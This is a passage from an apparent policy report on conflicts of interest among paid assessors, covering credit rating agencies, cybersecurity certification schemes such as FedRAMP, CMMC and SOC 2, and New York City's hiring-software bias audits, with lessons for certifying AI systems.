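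The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. In their summary, Jiang and colleagues estimate that it reduced the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in the economy would not explain this, since the study compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

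*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more charitable explanation, which is that companies may tell an agency more when they hire it. The study found that issuer-paid ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default after the switch, and that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. This is a serious objection, because a higher rating is not inflated if the company is safer. Better information does not as easily explain why S&P's ratings rose where fees were higher, though large issuers may also have had more to disclose. The 1970s evidence therefore shows that the payer affected the ratings, but not whether investors were worse off.

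Returning to charging investors for ratings might not help much where rules depend on those ratings. Investors who must hold extra capital against risky bonds also benefit when an agency rates a risky bond as safe. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. A council allowed to buy only certified chatbots could have a similar interest in a lenient certifier, particularly if it has already chosen the chatbot it wants.

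### More agencies, worse ratings

Policymakers often hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying Fitch's growth. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how S&P and Moody's behaved under more and less competition.

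The two larger agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. A typical increase in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after allowing for lasting differences between companies and changes in their finances. The ratings also became less informative. Companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

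Fitch did not choose its markets at random, so it might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict, and that could explain the pattern instead. But Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. They think the most likely explanation is reputation. Careful work costs an agency money now and earns it business later, so an agency has less reason to be careful if rivals are going to take much of that later business.

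Competition does not always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite an earlier study in which the arrival of a second agency made ratings of insurance companies more informative. Stock analysts also seem to do better work under competition, but investors pay them indirectly and can soon see whether their forecasts were right. For AI, this suggests that public bodies should not expect adding assessors to make assessments stricter while vendors choose who assesses them. More assessors could still reduce prices and waiting times.

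### Judgment added to a model

The agencies did the most damage with complex securities such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or other debts and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top one can be safe even if many of the debts are risky. If an agency calculates with its model that a $100 million pool is extremely unlikely to lose more than 30%, it can rate the top $70 million AAA. If it instead rates the top $82 million AAA, investors in that tranche start to lose money once the pool's losses pass 18%.

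Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one leading agency's model results for 916 CDOs with the ratings the agency gave. According to a 2009 version of the study, 393 of the CDOs held loans and 373 held mostly mortgage-backed securities. The agency adjusted the model's result upward in 84% of cases. On average, the AAA-rated share of a CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied.

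Griffin and Tang found that the agency raised the AAA share most for the CDOs that looked worst in the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share according to the model, the agency raised the share from 42.6% to 69.4%, but it made almost no change in the fifth with the largest share. The agencies had always said that committees, not software, decided ratings, and judgment can improve on a model. But the managers' experience and features such as insurance did not explain the adjustments, and the CDOs with larger adjustments had more downgrades later.

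The agency had also relaxed the standard it used in the model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own standard for AA. Allowing for both problems, Griffin and Tang calculated that the AAA tranches had, on average, the protection of a BBB bond. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings remained.

Banks that designed CDOs could run the agencies' software for free before asking for a rating. This saved time, but it also let them adjust a deal until it just passed. If a bank and an agency disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. Agencies may also have adjusted their ratings in response to competition. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that agencies adjusted their results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both S&P and Moody's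 defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which would not be expected if banks were simply shopping for the best rating. A second opinion gives a buyer little protection if each assessor is trying to match the other's leniency.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the agencies, and the practice of clients paying for ratings, on the ground that even in these markets bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That is compatible with the evidence from CDOs. Suppose 20% of AAA tranches, 40% of BBB tranches and 60% of BB tranches default. The agency has ranked them correctly, which helps an investor comparing two tranches. But a regulator that lets banks treat AAA tranches as nearly riskless has made a disastrous mistake. Similarly, a public body that requires AI systems to reach a pass mark needs to know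 how good a system at that mark is, not just that systems above it are better than those below.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*, ordinary corporate ratings reportedly escaped the worst of these problems, although the same agencies issued them and the rated companies paid. Client payment alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse. Corporate bonds had long default records and outsiders could read the companies' accounts, whereas CDOs were new and outsiders could see little of what they held. Most AI systems, like CDOs, are new and hard for outsiders to inspect.

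### Agencies that also sell advice

The closest parallel to readiness services comes from India. Since 2010 its regulator has required rating agencies to disclose which companies buy other services from them, such as risk management advice, consulting and computing. Baghai and Becker (2018) used these disclosures in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, 473 of which bought such services.

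Baghai and Becker compared ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year, because companies that buy advice may be stronger than companies that don't. An agency that also sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not, equivalent to one extra notch for three companies in ten. For companies near the grades that matter for regulation and contracts, the difference was about one notch, but Baghai and Becker advise caution about this result because they chose these companies partly by their ratings.

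Companies the agency had advised had a default rate about one percentage point higher than others with the same rating, in a sample where the average was 3.8% a year. This counts against the possibility that the agency had learned from its advisory work that these companies were safer than they looked, because they should then have defaulted no more often than the others. The evidence is better than most of the research on auditors' consulting fees, because the study compares two judgments of the same company and checks them against later defaults.

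Baghai and Becker could not tell whether the agencies favoured good customers or the companies had learned from the advice how to get a better rating. The result is much the same for an AI buyer, but the remedies differ. A bonus scheme that ignores advisory sales would address the favouritism, but only tests that a vendor has not seen would stop it from learning how to satisfy an assessor without improving its chatbot.

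The Indian agencies sold the other services through separate subsidiaries, with internal barriers between them and the analysts, but the ratings still differed. Some services are too close to rating work to be separated from it. Before a merger, for example, a company can pay an agency to say what rating it would receive afterwards, much as a vendor can pay for a readiness assessment. In 2003 the SEC found that the same analysts did this work and the later rating. In 2001, a year before Fitch began to sell the service, its chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, said the agency had held back because once an agency has guaranteed a company an AAA, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards".

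### The reforms after 2008

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and find other ways to judge whether a borrower was sound. Under the SEC's revised capital rule, brokerage firms can assess bonds themselves, following written policies. This ended the rating agencies' legal privilege under that rule, but a firm that assesses its own bonds has an interest in the result. States, which make most insurance rules, still use ratings, as do many private contracts.

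A second group of reforms dealt with disclosure. Rules from the SEC (2014) require issuers and underwriters of asset-backed securities to publish the findings of any outside firm they hire to check the underlying loans, so buyers can see more than the final rating. The AI equivalent would be to publish the assessor's test results along with the certificate.

The SEC also barred people involved in sales and marketing from taking part in ratings. Since 2009 it had banned self-review by forbidding an agency to rate a security it had helped design. But feedback can be hard to separate from design help. The SEC accepted that issuers change their plans in response to what analysts tell them during a rating, and thought restricting this information would make the process more opaque. An AI assessor who explains why a chatbot failed faces the same problem.

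Lawmakers also considered taking the choice of agency away from the issuer. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, but the final act only required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC reported to Congress in December 2012 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*) but has not adopted such a system, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

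It is hard to say how well the reforms worked because several took effect at once, and investors who had lost money on AAA securities would have become more careful even without new rules. SEC staff inspect the agencies every year, and GRIP's *SEC publishes annual report on rating agencies* describes findings about communications and internal controls. Such inspections can show whether an agency follows its procedures, but not whether its ratings have become more accurate. India provides a more direct test of disclosure and internal barriers. Both were in place throughout the years Baghai and Becker studied, and neither removed the effect of advisory fees, though disclosure may have reduced it.

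Coffee (2010) argues that piecemeal reform cannot remove the agencies' conflicts of interest, and discusses having subscribers pay for ratings so that agencies compete for investors' favour. In *Ratings Reform* (2011), a later version of the same paper, he also blames the agencies' near immunity from liability. The US Justice Department accused S&P of letting its business with investment banks influence its ratings, but S&P did not settle until February 2015, more than seven years after the mass downgrades began, when it agreed to pay $1.375 billion.

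### Judgments without a default to test them

Default rates eventually show whether an agency's ratings were reasonable. One default proves little, since a few safe companies will fail, but if 10% of an agency's AAA bonds default, the agency has plainly made a mistake. This test is slow because bonds often run for ten or twenty years, but researchers have used it to show that the Indian ratings and the CDO adjustments were too generous.

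Some AI criteria can be tested against later events in a similar way. A welfare office can compare its chatbot's answers about housing benefit with officials' later decisions and count how often they differ. But no later event will show whether a system was explainable enough or had adequate human oversight. An assessor who is too generous on these points may never be proved wrong, so reputation is an even weaker check on such assessors than it was on the rating agencies.

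Researchers also had two or more ratings of the same company or bond, on nearly the same scale. Jiang and colleagues could not have measured the effect of S&P's switch without the ratings from Moody's. An AI vendor normally hires one assessor for a system, and the report may cover risks that the vendor chose. If advisory fees made AI assessors as lenient as the Indian agencies, nobody could currently detect it from the published reports. A public body could collect the evidence by paying a second assessor that does no other business with the vendor to repeat a sample of assessments under the same criteria.

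## What cybersecurity certification shows about accredited private assessors

Cybersecurity certification schemes are meant to make it harder to shop around for a favorable assessment than it is for a credit rating. The assessor usually doesn't write the criteria, and in many schemes an outside body has to approve the assessor first.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, approves cloud services for US government agencies. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that supply the US Defense Department. SOC 2 is the security report in the accountants' SOC family, and software companies show it to their customers. TRUSTe was a private seal that websites displayed as a sign that they respected visitors' privacy.

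| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Who assesses | Who pays the assessor | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | US government | Private firm with FedRAMP's approval | Cloud company | FedRAMP, though agencies may start using the service earlier |
| CMMC, with outside assessment | US government | Private firm with the accreditation body's approval | Defence supplier | The same private firm |
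| SOC 2 | American Institute of CPAs | Accounting firm | Company under examination | The same accounting firm |
| TRUSTe | TRUSTe | TRUSTe, relying mainly on the website's own answers | Website | TRUSTe |

The organisation under assessment pays for the assessment in all four schemes, but FedRAMP is the only one in which a government office reviews the assessor's work before giving final approval.

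### Laboratories that vendors choose

Governments once did more of this testing themselves. In 1970 a task force advised the US Defense Department that the agency responsible for a computer system should have experts inspect it, and the National Security Agency later evaluated products on that principle. In two newer schemes, FIPS-140 for encryption equipment and the Common Criteria for many kinds of product, commercial laboratories do the testing. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) explain in *How Certification Systems Fail* that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.

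A government body still licenses the laboratories and grants the certificate after reading the laboratory's report. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and strict laboratories complained that their standards lost them business. Those laboratories had an interest in blaming their standards, since they could also have lost business by being slow or expensive.

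A vendor with nothing to hide can still prefer a lenient laboratory. Suppose two laboratories both meet the minimum standard for a licence, but one takes 12 weeks and asks 40 questions, while the other takes six weeks and asks 15. A vendor that expects to earn €50,000 a week from its product would gain €300,000 by choosing the second.

Murdoch and colleagues also describe a payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300, that sellers advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Such terminals have to resist devices that record customers' PINs, but a criminal could record PINs from this one by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried them unencrypted. A licensed laboratory had tested the terminal for a scheme run by APACS, the British banks' trade body. The government body that issues Common Criteria certificates had played no part. Murdoch and colleagues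 asked for the report but did not get it, and they could not find out which laboratory had done the work. The failure is therefore better evidence against using an official scheme's name without its oversight than against the official scheme itself.

Official evaluations can also miss serious problems if they cover the wrong part of a product. The IBM 4758, a device that protects banks' encryption keys, achieved the highest FIPS-140 level for its resistance to physical tampering. The evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled how banks could use the keys. That software would export a secret key only if it was encrypted with another long key. An attacker could have the device create two short keys, find their values by trying every possibility (which took two days in 2001), and join them into a long key. The device would then export the bank's secret keys encrypted with a key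 the attacker knew.

The hardware was as tough as the certificate claimed, but that was not enough to keep the banks' keys secret. An AI certificate could have the same gap if it covered a chatbot's language model but not the documents and instructions a welfare office had added to it.

Secrecy makes such gaps harder to find. Visa and Mastercard ran their own certification schemes for payment systems without publishing the processes or results. When customers disputed a transaction, banks cited certification in court as evidence that the system was secure, but often withheld the report. Customers' experts then could not check what the laboratory had tested.

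### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

An easy certificate can also attract the wrong applicants. Economists call this *adverse selection*. In insurance, bad drivers have more reason than good ones to buy generous cover. Similarly, a site that plans to spam its visitors may gain much more from a privacy seal than a well-known shop whose customers already trust it. If the certifier hardly checks, that site can get the seal as easily as an honest one.

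Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on about half a million of the most popular websites, using traffic data from a large US internet provider. The study compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in every form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

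SiteAdvisor's tests classed 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without one (2.5%). A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

Sites with seals tend to be more complex, and a complex site can fail an automated test in more ways. But the difference remained significant when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or email forms. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the study discloses.

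A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe had no rule against spyware or against sending large numbers of emails. The privacy policy of one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, allowed it to share visitors' addresses, and a test address entered there received 485 emails a week. The site could meet TRUSTe's criteria while doing things most visitors would expect a trust seal to rule out. The study therefore shows mainly that the criteria were poor, not that TRUSTe failed to apply them.

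Separate evidence suggests that TRUSTe's enforcement was weak. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and Edelman's study and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This suggests that TRUSTe did check applicants, but the change could be a rewritten privacy policy, which would not require a site to send fewer emails.

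TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. By SiteAdvisor's measure, none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to apply recent ratings to earlier years, so the trend could be misleading if some sites had changed. Still, the trend fits a plausible account in which reputable early members made the seal valuable and less reputable companies then bought it.

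A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, required websites to join a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, too few to rule out chance. Among complex sites, membership was associated with being less trustworthy, though not significantly. BBBOnLine's larger problem was limited capacity. It issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

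A public body could run a similar test on an AI seal by comparing complaints about certified and uncertified suppliers. It would need to record complaints about both in the same way, and do so before it required the seal in its tenders, because afterwards it would have no uncertified suppliers to compare.

### Microsoft's government cloud

Under FedRAMP, government staff can question a private assessor's report, a safeguard that TRUSTe lacked. In 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica described how this worked for GCC High, a group of Microsoft services, including email, that handles sensitive government data. Its account draws on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some anonymous.

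Microsoft hired the security firm Coalfire to assess GCC High and later replaced it with another, Kratos. The Justice Department did its own review and approved the product in early 2020. FedRAMP's staff then asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out those details. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, told ProPublica that there was no standard for drawing the diagrams. His complaint about vague criteria is fair, but FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, and former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail.

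A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to tell a client or put in a report. This helped the government learn of problems, but it also meant FedRAMP expected some official reports to be incomplete, and agencies that read only those reports could not know what the assessor had withheld.

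Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and it does not consider its own discussions with FedRAMP a back channel. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, argues that clients paying their auditors creates no inherent conflict if the auditors meet ethical and contractual standards. It told ProPublica that assessors should report problems as formal findings.

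Kratos's exact role is also unclear. Microsoft told ProPublica for an earlier article that it enlisted the firm to shepherd it through the initial approval processes and then carry out annual assessments. "Shepherd" may refer only to the formal assessment. If Kratos also advised Microsoft on how to pass, it later judged a product it had helped to prepare.

FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have led to the firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

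In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP told Microsoft that it was ending the process. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should simply accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor. He later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP chooses who may audit and then rejects their answers, "that's not a 'me' problem". A company that pays for an official assessment can reasonably expect it to count, but if FedRAMP had to accept every report from an approved firm, a vendor could settle the result by choosing the right firm.

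A new FedRAMP team reopened the review in 2024. It finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the product on 26 December 2024, but warned agencies about unknown risks. Even a strict assessor might not have changed this outcome, because agencies had come to depend on the product before the government finished its checks, and a refusal would have disrupted them.

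Microsoft calls the reporting flawed and says that agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP carried out a comprehensive review. It told ProPublica that it had never received the 2024 team's criticism. ProPublica does not link any theft of data to the missing diagrams, so the case is evidence that the review was weak but does not show that a better one would have prevented a breach.

FedRAMP now has less capacity for such disputes. ProPublica reported that it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while approving record numbers of products. The GSA said the program's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. Customers of cloud services with a C5 report also have to decide for themselves in Germany, and many agencies lack the staff to do so.

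### The dispute at the Pentagon's accreditation body

*Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024) reports that before CMMC, the Defense Department mostly accepted suppliers' own statements that they met its security requirements and verified only some of them. Under the new program, private firms would check many suppliers. The department gave a non-profit, founded in January 2020 and now called The Cyber AB, an exclusive contract to approve those firms.

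The company's volunteer board soon had its own conflict of interest. In September 2020 it advertised a five-level "Partnership Program", according to Daily's *CMMC AB Proposes “Pay to Play” Program*. Fifty companies could buy the Bronze level for $5,000 each, and three could buy the Diamond level for $500,000 each. The three Diamond places alone would have raised $1.5 million, possibly from firms that the accreditation body would later have to approve or discipline.

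Defence contractors objected, and the body quickly removed the offer from its website. The board then voted out its chairman, Ty Schieber, and its head of communications, Mark Berman, who had promoted the scheme without the full board's approval, according to FedScoop's *CMMC board ousts chairman and other top member*. The Defense Department denied that anyone had forced them out. Some board members had already lost confidence in Schieber during contract talks with the department, so the sponsorship scheme may not have been the only reason for the vote.

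The accreditation body needed money because it had to build an accreditation system with volunteers. Raising that money from the firms it supervised would have given the body the same reason to be lenient that assessors already had. In April 2021, Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* reported that several board members also worked as cybersecurity consultants, which critics thought gave them an unfair advantage in selling help with the program.

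### The separation rules that followed

Federal regulations now address both problems. Under *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, the accreditation body must show the Defense Department all its plans for raising revenue, including fees and partnerships. Its staff, directors and members of its accreditation and appeals committees must disclose actual, potential or perceived conflicts of interest to the department. For a one-year "cooling off period" after they leave, they may not work with the body or take part in the program's main activities.

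The regulation also separates advice from assessment. Nobody may take part in a certification assessment if, in the past three years, they "served as a consultant to prepare the organization for any CMMC assessment". An assessor may still advise other suppliers, so the rule protects individual assessments while letting firms do both kinds of work.

An accreditor can enforce such a ban only if it knows whom each firm has advised. eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires assessment firms to keep a record of their consulting clients, along with contracts and working papers, for six years. Each assessment team must have at least two certified assessors, and another certified assessor outside the team must manage the quality review. Government specialists assess the firm's own security. Within 27 months of authorisation, the firm must meet ISO/IEC 17020, an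 international standard for inspection bodies.

Two firms could still get around the ban on self-review by referring clients to each other. Each would prepare its own clients for assessment and recommend the other firm as the assessor. Neither would assess a supplier it had advised, but each would have a reason to pass the other's clients. A broader clause in the regulation requires everyone in the program to avoid actual or perceived conflicts, and it might cover this arrangement. But the accreditor would first have to discover the referrals, and the list of a firm's own consulting clients would not reveal them.

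The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how the cybersecurity certification program approved assessors and made ten recommendations. It warned that without an effective approval process, the Defense Department could not be sure that all its assessors were qualified.

### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

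On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the program's second phase, due to start on 10 November, and set up a task force to reform it, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. The department also ordered officials to remove requirements for outside assessment from current tenders and contracts, according to *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) by the law firm Troutman. Suppliers still have to meet the underlying security requirements and report incidents.

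One problem was a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were around 100 assessment firms and that experts thought the program needed thousands. FedScoop had put the number of defence contractors at 300,000. If just one in ten needed an outside assessment over three years, each of the 100 firms would have to complete 100 a year. Strict rules on who may assess probably make such a shortage worse, although the government could have started training assessors earlier.

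SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for views on reform, and that over half supported the pause. Many came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments, so the responses are better evidence of the program's cost than of its effect on security. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wanted the program to rely less on assessments of a single point in time.

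For now, the department relies on suppliers' self-assessments and on checks led by government staff. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that self-assessment scores reached a record high in 2026 while contractors doubted their accuracy. Some suppliers may have improved, but without outside checks the department cannot easily tell them apart from suppliers that only graded themselves more generously. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the program.

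### The allegations about Delve's compliance reports

SOC 2 relies on an accountant's independent opinion. Companies often use software to collect the evidence, and one supplier, Delve, faced serious allegations in March 2026. The anonymous author DeepDelver claimed in *Delve* to work for a Delve client and to have examined audit reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that audit conclusions existed before the periods they covered had ended. The audit reports also allegedly described security controls as effective despite missing evidence on matters such as staff access and the testing of incident response plans. An early conclusion would be a much more serious fault than poor record-keeping, because an auditor writing in March about January to June cannot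 know whether staff will review access rights correctly in May.

Delve denied the claims. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a less reliable account from a compliance website, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used identical templates. Shared wording alone is weak evidence, because accountants' reports contain a lot of standard text, but identical test results for companies with different systems would be harder to explain.

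If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may have relied on reports based on little testing. Delve's defence places the responsibility on the auditors, but their independence is also in dispute, so the concern remains. A software company that brings many clients to the same auditor could have more influence over that auditor than any single client. A rule against auditors advising their own clients wouldn't address this influence, because the software company prepares the clients for the audit.

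AI assessments could develop the same way. A company might sell software that collects test results, drafts the required policies and introduces the client to an assessor. This could make assessments affordable for small vendors, but a public buyer would need to know who had run the tests. The buyer could ask the assessor for the test dates and some of the raw results, which an assessor who had only signed a template would find difficult to produce.

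### What an accreditor can enforce

An accreditor can check whether assessors have the right training, whether enough people work on each case, and whether the firm has advised the client before. CMMC's rules are fairly strong on all three. They would probably prevent a consultant from openly certifying its own work, which many AI frameworks still allow.

Making clients candid is much harder. According to ProPublica, the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly hiding weaknesses in a cloud platform from outside assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which said it had brought the matter to the government's attention. A qualified and independent assessor could still miss a problem that a client deliberately concealed.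 An AI vendor could similarly show an assessor a different version of its chatbot from the one residents use.

Accreditation also leaves clients free to choose the most lenient approved assessor. The accreditor can remove firms that fall below a minimum standard, but it has little reason to act against one that is slightly more lenient than its competitors on every borderline question. With around 100 assessors and long waits, removing even one would delay other suppliers, who would complain to the same department that had asked for stricter checks.

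This kind of leniency is visible only across many assessments. CMMC assessors have to upload their final reports to a government database, so the Defense Department could compare how often each firm passes its clients. If one firm passed 95% and the others averaged 80%, that firm might be lenient, or its clients might be better prepared. Government assessors could find out which by repeating a random sample of its assessments. Visitors to TRUSTe-certified sites and most SOC 2 customers had no such database.

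## What the first AI audit regimes have shown

Private firms already assess AI systems under a few arrangements that have begun to produce a public record. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the EU requires the largest online platforms to commission an audit every year. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic's offices, though no law required this.

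### New York's audits of hiring software

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores job applicants or recommends which of them to interview. According to guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers and employment agencies may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and they have notified candidates. The city passed the law in 2021, but DCWP began enforcing it only on 5 July 2023, after two public hearings and two revisions of its rules, as CIO Dive reported.

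The main calculation is the impact ratio. An auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool recommends, and divides it by the rate of the group that does best. Suppose a supermarket chain's tool produces these results (the figures are invented, and the city's rules cover more racial groups than two):

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
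|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 500 | 225 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 300 | 126 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Black women | 300 | 105 | 35% | 0.70 |

The auditor also has to compare the sexes and the races separately. The tool recommends 47.3% of men and 41.3% of women, a ratio of 0.87. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is 0.81. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Neither ratio is that low, even though the tool recommends Black women much less often than any other group, so the city was right to also require comparisons that combine sex and race.

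But the city set no minimum ratio, so the supermarket chain could publish its result of 0.70 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might still cite the figure in a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

For a tool that gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00. If the employer then interviews the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview. The required calculation would not show this ratio of 0.25.

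The choice of data also affects an audit's results. Employers can share one audit based on their pooled records. If one employer's tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, another's does the reverse, and each has 1,000 applicants of each sex, the pooled ratio is 1.00 and applicants can't see the disparity at either employer. Auditors can also leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as they disclose it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). City officials left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what other evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

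Some auditors filled these gaps themselves. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practising auditors describe writing their own criteria for audits under the New York law. Eticas, an auditing company, turned its own bias framework into software that automates compliance. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list limitations of the city's approach, including in impact ratios and data reliability. Both work for Eticas, so they know these problems from practice and also have a product to sell to employers who face them.

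### Who counts as an independent auditor

The law requires "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" and leaves the definition to DCWP. DCWP's first draft, in September 2022, excluded people who used or developed the tool, but an employer could still appoint staff from another department. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that compulsory outside audits were not feasible because the profession was new and had no agreed standards. It had a point about the standards, but DCWP tightened the definition anyway.

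Under the final rule, an auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Audit firms had reason to welcome this, because employers that could not use their in-house teams needed outside auditors. DCWP briefed the firms on the law at a *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) shortly before enforcement began.

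The definition covers ownership and employment more thoroughly than consulting. An employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. A firm that advised a vendor on which records to keep and which data to submit could probably audit the same tool a few months later, since such advice is arguably not "developing" it. The Pentagon's cybersecurity program would have barred that firm from the audit for three years.

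Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for a 2024 study of the New York audits. They found wide disagreement over who was a legitimate auditor, and heard that auditors struggled to get the data they needed. They also concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of the tools it covers. Under the final rule, a tool used as one of several factors is covered only if it carries more weight than any other factor. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interviewer's score 45% therefore needs no audit, even if the tool decides most close cases.

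### Few published audits and weak enforcement

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and cites the finding by Groves and colleagues that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a more systematic search, in which student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or about 5%. The compliance rate is unknown, because nobody outside an employer can tell whether it uses a tool the law covers. The rate would be 5% if all 391 did and 100% if only the 18 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that the law does not cover.

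The number of audits did grow. Other researchers who tried to collect every published audit had found 116 by early November 2024. They had great trouble locating the documents and extracting figures from them, and a job applicant with only an afternoon to search would probably give up.

In December 2025 the office of the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of DCWP's compliance reviews.

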